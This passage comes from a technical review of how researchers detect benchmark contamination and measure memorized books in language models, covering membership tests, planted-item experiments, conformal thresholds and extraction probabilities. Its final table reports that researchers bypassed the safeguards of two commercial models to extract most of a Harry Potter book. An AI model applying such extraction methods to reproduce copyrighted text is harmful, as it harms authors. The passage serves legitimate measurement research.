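On real benchmarks, the comparison set became the main problem. OLMo 2's developers trained it on the training split of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic. LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged GSM8K in the 1-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, but it also wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP in all three. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the official training and test splits of these benchmarks differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the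 test reports this difference as training.

The Polish models provide even clearer evidence. In all 11 models, the method flagged the training split of an alignment dataset, which is used to adjust a model's behaviour late in training. Only three of the models had trained on it. Five of the others were base models, which had not been through that stage.

Across the study, LLM Dataset Inference flagged 14 of the 24 training splits that a model had not seen, and 23 of the 48 that it had. It missed the medical exam dataset MedQA-USMLE in all seven medical models that had trained on it. Whether the method flagged a training split was therefore poor evidence of whether the model had trained on it. It flagged no test splits, but none of the models had trained on one, so the study does not show how well the method would detect a leaked test set.

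Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because its generator had too little text to train on. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the generator produced endings that a text classifier distinguished from real ones with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The method missed all 16 training sets and wrongly flagged four of the 16 held-out sets, so only 12 of its 32 results were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues then used the endings released by the method's inventors, whose generator had trained on nearly all of each part. The classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose to 23.

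The better generator removed every false positive, but the method still found only seven of the 16 training sets. It missed web pages and Stack Exchange posts in all four models, although Zhao and colleagues had reported detecting both in a Pythia model of similar size. Few benchmarks have enough text for a good generator. GSM8K's test split, with 1,319 questions, was too small for the method to run.

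CoDeC could not tell the splits of a dataset apart. On Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, it scored the training texts at 92% to 97% and the held-out texts at 96% to 98%. On GSM8K, the training split's score fell from 86% in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 56% and 17% in the larger ones, although all three had trained on it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, CoDeC flagged the unseen test split but not the training split. On average, OLMo 2's pre-training sources scored highest, its post-training data lower and benchmarks used only for evaluation lowest, but the groups overlapped. Zawalski and colleagues never claimed that CoDeC identifies individual splits, so its low total mostly shows that it is unsuited to that task.

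### Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2

Zarzecki and colleagues also applied LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC to released models from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families. The developers have not fully disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot check these results, and the 335 outcomes do not include them.

Most of the families had high CoDeC scores on GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, and LLM Dataset Inference often flagged the training splits. Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores and was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on the GSM8K training split.

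The flags on MMLU and DROP are weak evidence of contamination, because the same test flagged both in OLMo 2, which was trained on neither. The GSM8K results are more informative, because the test flagged Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not Gemma 3. All three families were tested on the same two splits, so a difference between the splits large enough to trigger the test by itself would probably have triggered it for Gemma 3 too. Training on the suspected split is therefore a reasonable explanation for those flags, though models can also differ in how they respond to the same small difference in style.

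The evidence that Gemma 3 did not train on GSM8K is weaker, because the test missed more than half of the training splits that models with known data had seen. Training on GSM8K's training split would not be misconduct, since the split is meant for that. This comparison did not address whether any of these models saw the test questions, which determine the published scores.

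## Experiments that plant benchmark items in training

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about the flags on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 by planting benchmark items in the training data themselves. They randomly choose which questions to include and hold back the rest as matched controls, so that, apart from chance, the two groups differ only in exposure. They also control how often each question appears, when it appears in training and how it is worded, so they can vary one of these at a time.

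Some experiments also train a clean twin, a second model that gets the same training without the planted items. The effect of exposure is then

effect = (planted − held-out, in the exposed model) − (planted − held-out, in the clean twin)

where each term is an average membership score. If the planted questions happen to be easier than the held-out ones, they score higher in both models, and the subtraction removes the difference.

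### Sampled answers against probabilities

In March 2026, Sela used planted items to compare CDD, which looks for near-identical answers in repeated samples, with perplexity and Min-K% Prob. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K, Sela drew 500 problems at random, used 300 as ordinary fine-tuning data, planted 100 and held out 100. The planted problems and their solutions appeared in the fine-tuning data one, five or ten times. Sela did the same with MATH and, in smaller groups, with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems.

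The runs also differed in how many weights they trained. Some trained only a small adapter with less than 0.2% as many weights as the model, some trained a larger adapter with 4% to 6%, and some updated all the model's weights. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that each test classified correctly on the largest model after three epochs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Weights trained | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% Prob |
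|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Small adapter | 5 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Small adapter | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| Larger adapter | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| Larger adapter | 5 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger adapter | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 5 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

CDD worked well only when models were trained on ten copies of each problem with at least the larger adapter. Perplexity and Min-K% Prob performed about equally well and detected much lighter exposure. In the two smaller models, CDD had an AUC of 0.50 even after full fine-tuning on ten copies of each problem, while perplexity separated planted from held-out problems perfectly.

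One GSM8K problem asks how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more (the answer is 29). After training on ten copies with the small adapter, the 410-million-parameter model answered 42 in its most likely solution and 38 in a random sample. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it wrote out the official solution both times. CDD can detect only the second model's behaviour. The first model's training loss had fallen from 2.35 to 1.26, so it had learned from the data. But at a loss of 1.26 per token, the probability of writing a particular 100-token solution is only about 10^−55.

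Some of the weaker detections in the study may be due to chance. Sela used the best threshold for each score. With 100 planted and 100 held-out problems, a score with no signal would still classify about 54% correctly on average at its best threshold, and with HumanEval's 32 and 32, about 58%. This doesn't affect the main result, because AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. With the small adapter and ten copies, perplexity had an AUC of 0.86 on GSM8K and CDD had 0.50. Over nine random splits of the problems, CDD's accuracy never exceeded 51%.

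These results show that probabilities can reveal exposure well before CDD detects it in sampled text. They don't rule out other tests on sampled text. CDD only counts near-copies among 50 answers, and Sela notes that a test comparing the whole range of answers might detect subtler changes. The results are also consistent with CDD's original success on 7-billion-parameter models, where even a small adapter has about 4 million trainable weights, compared with 98,000 for the same adapter on the 70-million-parameter model.

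### Exact copies, paraphrases, shuffled words and answers

Sela's probability tests scored wording that the model had trained on. Leaked questions may reach a model in a different form, and Shihab and colleagues measured how much of the signal remains when they do. They trained Pythia 160M for 400 more steps on text from the Pile, mixing in 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, four times each. Another 200 SQuAD questions served as controls. They used five random seeds, and for each seed they also trained a matching model without the SQuAD questions.

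The planted material took four forms: the exact question and answer, a paraphrase of the question, the same text with its words shuffled, and the answer alone. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases. The team kept a paraphrase only if it left the answer intact, shared at most 60% of its distinct words with the original, and had the same meaning according to two classifiers. The model produced an acceptable paraphrase for 138 of the 200 questions.

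The table gives the effect of exposure on the average loss, in standard deviations of the clean model's scores. The last two columns are approximate conversions using the formulas from the previous section.

| Planted form | Effect | AUC for single questions | Questions needed, relative to exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
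| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | 0.50 | No signal |

The first three forms ranked in the same order with every seed. A paraphrase produced about 70% as much signal as an exact copy, so an audit would need roughly twice as many questions to detect paraphrases as reliably as exact copies.

The answer-only result shows why the clean twin's results need to be subtracted. In an earlier version of the experiment, which did not subtract them, the planted and held-out questions differed by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and by at least 0.12 with each of three seeds, which looked like a weak but repeatable signal. In the five-seed version, the raw difference was 0.19, but the clean twins, whose continued training contained no SQuAD items, had a similar difference between the same two groups of questions, so no difference remained after subtraction. Shihab and colleagues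 call the apparent signal baseline drift. Two random groups of 200 questions commonly differ by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the raw measure ignores the direction of the difference, so it is positive even when exposure has no effect.

Wording alone may not explain the ordering, because the paraphrase runs used fewer planted questions than the others, and a bare answer contains much less text than a question with its answer. With five seeds, a simple test of direction cannot give a p-value below 1/32, or 0.094 after correction for three comparisons. Pythia's original training data may also have included SQuAD, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional exposure.

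### How repetition strengthens the signal

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, studied repetition in a realistic training run, though they planted documents instead of benchmark questions. They reran the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to plant. The official OLMo 2 model was the control, since it had trained on the same data in the same order except where the planted documents replaced the original text.

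For documents the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the average log-probability per token by 0.022 relative to the held-out partners, making each token about 2% more probable. The planted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Average loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K% Prob, which use no reference model, barely detected the effect, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53. Subtracting the log-probability under the clean twin raised the AUC to 0.77. Another official run, with the same data in a different order, gave an AUC of 0.75 when used as the reference.

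Additional copies strengthened the signal almost in proportion to their number. The table shows this for arXiv papers, with the clean twin as the reference model.

| Copies | Gain in log-probability per token | Papers caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

With 32 copies, the gain was 0.73, which roughly doubles the probability of each token. The detection rates for repeated papers are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, and one or two held-out papers determined the threshold.

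Repetition can raise benchmark scores too. Bordt and colleagues mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model correctly answered 52% of held-out questions, compared with 68% of questions that appeared four times in its training data, 82% of those that appeared 12 times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

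Scores rose here after far fewer copies than in the MATH experiment described earlier, where they jumped at around a hundred copies. The difference is probably due in part to how the models answered. In the MATH experiment, the model had to write out a solution, while Bordt's team took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, so a small change in probability could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

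### Forgetting and later training

The effect of a planted item fades as training continues on other text. Bordt and colleagues spread 12 copies of each question through the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. After about 40 tokens per parameter, the model scored 18 percentage points higher on the planted questions than on the held-out ones. In a run with about 300 tokens per parameter, the difference was within the margin of error. The team also added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that increase disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

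A model seems to forget planted questions completely only if it trains on new text. When Bordt's team trained a small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the gap in loss between planted and held-out questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. The model retained the most from questions whose copies were spread evenly through training.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns at a larger scale. The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted up to 256 copies of book passages, biographies and benchmark questions. Models memorized planted material less when the same number of copies appeared in the larger training set, and they could forget material that stopped appearing.

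An auditor who has only the finished model can't tell how much it has forgotten, so Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 points during training. Documents planted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had gained 0.084 per token when first measured after exposure, and 21% of that gain remained at the end of training. Documents planted after update 20,000 had gained 0.022, of which 82% remained. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018.

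This happened because the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, fell steadily to zero. Documents seen late in training therefore had a smaller initial effect, but that effect had less time to fade. The near-perfect balance is specific to this schedule. In the LiRA experiments described earlier, texts from late in training were easier to detect.

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that later reinforcement learning can shrink the likelihood gap between members and non-members that these tests rely on. However, when Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through OLMo 2's official post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, 89% of the average gain from a single exposure remained. The AUC still fell from 0.77 to 0.70, partly because the documents' gains had changed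 relative to one another. Post-training may therefore weaken the evidence about a single text more than the evidence about a large collection.

### Exposure in other words and other languages

A test of exact wording can miss exposure that raises a benchmark score, because the score may depend on very few tokens. Suppose a multiple-choice item has 40 tokens, the last of which is the correct answer. Training on a paraphrase raises the probability of that answer from 0.4 to 0.8 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. A model that samples its answers would then be right twice as often, but the average log-probability of the item would rise by only 0.69/40, or 0.017, which is less than the effect of one exposure in Banaei's experiment. Min-K% Prob would change only if the answer was among the item's least probable tokens, and a detection score computed on the question alone would not change.

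Even a change of file format can weaken the signal. Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of some papers, which contains typesetting commands, and then scored text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect was about 35% as large as when they scored the LaTeX source (confidence interval 10% to 53%).

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines semantic duplicates, items that match a benchmark question in meaning but not in wording. OLMo 3's training data contained many of them, although its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, by up to 22 percentage points, but did not raise accuracy on a control benchmark. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, also improved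 accuracy on HumanEval, another coding benchmark.

Fine-tuning on a realistic amount of semantic duplicates also improved accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Any method that compares seen with unseen questions can therefore underestimate the inflation. If exposure raises accuracy by 15 points on seen questions and by 10 points on unseen ones, the comparison shows an inflation of only 5 points. The paper recommends also reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, which would reveal more of the total inflation.

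Related text can also cause the opposite error in a membership test, a false positive. In Banaei's experiment, arXiv papers made up about 90% of the planted tokens. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token relative to the clean twin, nearly twice the additional gain from planting a paper. When the team compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Training on similar text can therefore cause a false positive if the controls come from another field, and can hide an inflated benchmark score if the controls come from the same benchmark.

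Translating a test question removes nearly all overlap in wording with the original. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions translated into Arabic. They then tested the models on the original English questions.

| Model | MMLU accuracy without Arabic test questions | With all of them | Min-K%++ AUC with all of them |
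|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 0.34 |

Accuracy on MMLU rose with each increase in exposure in all four models, while the AUC of Min-K%++ on the English text stayed below 0.5 throughout. An auditor relying on that score would have found no sign of contamination. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model receives the passage that contains the answer, so remembering a question helps less.

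The accuracy gains may overstate the effect of the leaked content. Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic questions to a fixed English set, so models with more exposure also had more training overall. Some of the improvement could come from practice with the format, especially for Gemma, which began below the 25% expected from guessing. The Min-K%++ results are also hard to interpret because the team did not measure the score on models that had not seen the Arabic questions. An AUC of 0.34 may reflect a preexisting difference between the two groups of texts, which could hide a small rise from exposure.

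Abbas and colleagues also tried a test that needs only the models' answers. They asked each question in English, Arabic and French and measured how often a model gave the same answer in all three languages. For Gemma, this rate rose from 27% to 85% with full exposure. Its accuracy on the English questions was only 28%, so most of that agreement was probably on wrong answers. Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy, but its agreement rose only from 24% to 31%. Abbas and colleagues therefore present the test as a diagnostic, not proof of membership in the training data.

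### Model size and concentration of exposure

Short fine-tuning runs expose a model to benchmark questions far more intensively than an accidental leak on the web would. In Sela's GSM8K experiment, planted problems made up 25% of the fine-tuning examples when each appeared once and 77% when each appeared ten times. The main results come from three epochs, so the model saw even a single-copy problem three times. By comparison, Bordt and colleagues calculate that 10,000 benchmark questions, each seen once, would make up about 0.003% of the training tokens of a 774-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Both Sela and Shihab's team also tested their models soon after exposure, with little or no later training that could cause forgetting. The intensive exposure and early testing probably both make the signal stronger than it would be after an ordinary leak during pre-training.

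The small size of the models has the opposite effect. When Bordt's team trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter one. A larger model may therefore retain more from the same exposure. But developers also tend to train larger models on much more text, which dilutes each copy, so no simple correction accounts for both effects.

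Banaei and colleagues came closer to ordinary training, since planted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens, but they studied one model with 1 billion parameters. They also placed each document at the start of a training window and scored it in the same position, which may have made it easier to detect. In the largest of these experiments, Wei and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many.

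## Memorized passages measured by their probability

Anyone can download Llama 3's weights and use them to score a text, though nobody outside Meta can rerun its training with planted items. Researchers have used the weights of large released models to measure how much of particular books the models have memorized. They measure the extraction probability, which is the probability that a model, given the start of a passage, writes the rest word for word.

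### From one greedy answer to a probability

The usual check for memorization splits a 100-token training passage into a 50-token start and a 50-token continuation. The researcher gives the model the start, generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding, and checks whether they match the real continuation exactly.

Hayes and colleagues introduced probabilistic extraction in 2024. It uses the same split but multiplies the model's probabilities for the 50 real tokens to get the extraction probability. This takes one scoring pass and no sampling, so it needs about as much compute as the greedy check.

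*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of memorization that the greedy check misses, using a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B differs slightly from the book, so the check finds no memorization. But the book's exact text has a probability of 14.3%, just below the greedy continuation's 14.8%, so sampling from the model would produce the exact text about once in seven attempts.

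The studies below mostly assume that the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The calculation rescales the probabilities of those 40 tokens to sum to 1 and gives every other token a probability of zero, so a continuation with even one token outside the top 40 has a probability of zero. The calculation requires the 40 highest probabilities at each position, which is more than basic scoring access provides.

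### Two hundred books and 14 models

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues applied this method to whole books. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that several developers used for training. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

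The team moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, because cutting the book into consecutive pieces could split a memorized passage. This gave about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which over 50 tokens requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one continuation above a chosen probability.

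The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
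| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data did not determine whether a model memorized it. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized the most. That model also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, although only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages passed the 0.1% threshold. A model can therefore have a low average over a training set and still have memorized nearly all of one book.

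Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of about the same size. The team attributes such differences to training choices, such as how thoroughly a developer removes duplicates, but the experiments did not vary those choices.

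Each window supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model could write out a whole book. To test this with the first Harry Potter book, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", plus a chapter heading whenever it would otherwise have stopped. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. The team calls this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

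### Two negative controls

A high extraction probability could also mean that a passage is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure in two cases where the model could not have memorized the text from the book itself.

The first control used Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. The team scored *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorized. With Phi 4, continuations passed the 0.1% threshold in only four small areas, all containing famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The hits are good evidence that Phi 4 memorized the quotations, but it probably learned them from other sources, so it would be misleading to treat the hits as evidence that it trained on Coates's book.

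The second control used Llama models and four books published in 2025, after the models' training. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the threshold. No other continuation had a probability of even 10^−15, a trillion times smaller than 0.1%. Giving the model up to 800 tokens of preceding text did not change this result.

These controls suggest that 0.1% is far stricter than necessary for passages of this length. They do not show how much lower the threshold could justifiably be, or whether 0.1% is strict enough for shorter passages.

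### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues addressed both questions in July 2026 with a conformal test, which sets the threshold from the scores of matched controls. They describe it in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method, the way of scoring and the false-positive rate α before scoring any text.
2. Score N matched controls, such as passages from the same website written after the model's training.
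3. Calculate K = α(N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score.
4. Score the passage in the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so a passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. A passage passes if three controls score at least as high, because its p-value is (3 + 1)/5,001, or about 0.0008, but it fails if five do, because its p-value is then 6/5,001, or about 0.0012. As with canary strings, the false-positive guarantee comes from ranking, because a non-member from the same distribution has a 5/5,001 probability of ranking in the top five.

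This guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. For 95% of such sets, the actual false-positive rate would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also covers only one passage at a time. Keeping the chance of any false claim among 5,000 passages below 0.1% would require about five million controls under a simple correction for multiple tests.

The test can expose methods that succeed on almost any text. One earlier method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Using a modified version on Llama 2 13B, the team found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Finding a shorter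 prompt therefore doesn't show that the model memorized Gretzky's saying, though it may well have.

### False positives in short matches

The team applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from pages in the training data dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 controls from pages dated 2024. They first used the greedy check, with a 50-token start and a continuation of either 10 or 50 tokens.

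| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls | False-positive rate as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

Predictability alone would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions. The comparison does not identify which matches were these false positives. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. For 50-token continuations, even the 5% figure is too high, because the only control that the model reproduced contained text from before 2024.

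Extraction probabilities give a more precise comparison because a researcher can set the false-positive rate in advance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the extraction probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token continuations and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. The 2025 book study's fixed threshold of 0.001 would have been much too lenient for the short continuations and stricter than necessary for the long ones. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the team could claim memorization for 1.06% of training passages using 10-token continuations and 2.64% using 50-token ones, even though the model reproduced far fewer of the longer continuations.

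Errors in the controls can bias the result in either direction. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text that was probably in the training data, and ten of those had some of the highest scores. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing the twelve raised the share of passages with a valid claim from 0.44% to 3.06%. Training text among the controls makes the test miss memorized passages. Controls that are harder to predict than the tested passages set the threshold too low and cause false positives.

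The Wikipedia controls were newer than the training passages, as in WikiMIA, although the gap was smaller. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching controls to training passages can only be a best effort. So the objection that an outsider cannot know the true false-positive rate still applies to the choice of controls, though the test makes that choice explicit.

### Thresholds of 10^−27 to 10^−21

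An author usually wants to know about one particular book, which has no larger population of passages to sample. Cooper and colleagues therefore paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training. They scored every window in both books and set the threshold at the highest probability of any continuation in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

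The team first removed passages in the later books that quoted older texts, because a single famous line could have set the threshold for the entire book. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in Llama 3.1's training data.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold, Llama 3.1 70B | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times the threshold |
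|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | One window | Not reported |

A probability of 10^−21 for a 50-token passage is equivalent to about 38% per token. That is far below the 87% per token needed for the whole passage to have a probability of 0.1%, but no window of original prose in *The Secret of Secrets* reached even 10^−21.

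These thresholds have no certified false-positive rate, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and each comparison uses only one control book. If two unseen books were interchangeable, the highest score in the second would exceed the highest in the first about half the time, so a single window above the threshold is not evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 70B memorized effectively nothing from *Killer Instinct*. This kind of chance variation cannot explain coverage of 31% or more.

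Differences in style between an author's earlier and later books could still cause errors. A margin of a factor of 100,000 over 50 tokens means a probability only 26% higher per token, so passages close to the threshold are weak evidence on their own. The team also tried a single threshold of 10^−21 for all the books, which lowers the risk that an unusually unpredictable control book makes a training book look memorized. Thresholds also vary with the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they ranged from 10^−36 to 10^−22.

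### Passages that sampling would never produce

It would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10^−21. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Memorization of such passages can be measured from the model's probabilities even if they never appear in its output, as with the training texts that LiRA detected but nobody could extract.

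With 100,000 attempts per window, a researcher could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, while the probabilities support a claim of memorization for 68.5% of the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the threshold and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

A beam search using about as much compute as 20 random samples per window recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, including some passages that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed. How much text a user can extract in practice therefore depends on how much control they have over decoding.

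### What a failed test means

A passage that fails the conformal test may still have been in the training data, and the model may still have memorized it. All 5,000 Wikipedia passages tested were in OLMo 2's training data, but about 97% of them failed the test at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

A memorized passage can also go undetected because the prompt is too short. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at the 0.1% threshold was about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text and nearly 80% with 800. The model had memorized the additional passages, but the shorter prompt did not raise their probabilities above the threshold. Lengthening the prompt had no such effect on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, so the extra context did not make every text easy to predict.

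The conformal test limits how often it wrongly flags a passage as memorized, but not how much memorization it misses. Its results are therefore a lower bound on what the model has memorized, if the control passages match the tested ones.

### Near-verbatim passages

Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with trivial changes. For example, Llama 2 70B reproduced one window of *The Great Gatsby* nearly exactly with a probability of at least 77.7%, and the only difference was a space after a dash. To capture such cases, Cooper and colleagues add up the probabilities of all continuations within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original.

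Near-verbatim continuations are too numerous to score individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token original by at most two substitutions. Sampling could estimate their total probability, but a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold would take about 100,000 samples.

A modified beam search can instead give a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability. At each step before the last, it extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each of their 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. The last step keeps all the results, up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The lower bound is the sum of the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

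This works because a probable continuation can contain few tokens other than the model's top choices. Any other token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can therefore contain at most nine such tokens, so the search is likely to keep it.

For the *Gatsby* passage in the first example, the method raised the measured probability from 14.3% for the exact text to at least 71.6%. The team also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B.

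| Method | Exact matches only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for 5,000 later Wikipedia passages stayed close to zero, so allowing five edits did not produce many false positives.

The effect was larger for Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, where 1,606 windows reached 0.1% only when the calculation included near-verbatim versions. Of these, 1,289 had an exact probability of zero. Their near-verbatim probabilities averaged 8.6% and went as high as 86%. An exact probability of zero can result from a different edition's spelling or punctuation, so it is weak evidence that the model has not memorized the passage.

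The method requires the model's most likely next tokens at every step, and it can miss a passage if the search discards the relevant continuations too early. Exact scoring can detect more of the very improbable passages. At the matched threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, exact scoring covered 68.5% of the book, while the near-verbatim lower bound covered 51.5%.

### Books from commercial models

All these measurements require open weights or similar access. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers can establish from sampled text alone. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models whose interfaces gave no usable log-probabilities. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more.

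They compared the output with the book and counted only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words, in the right order, to exclude chance similarities. The table gives the best run for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Continued the book without the researchers bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Yes |
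| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | No |

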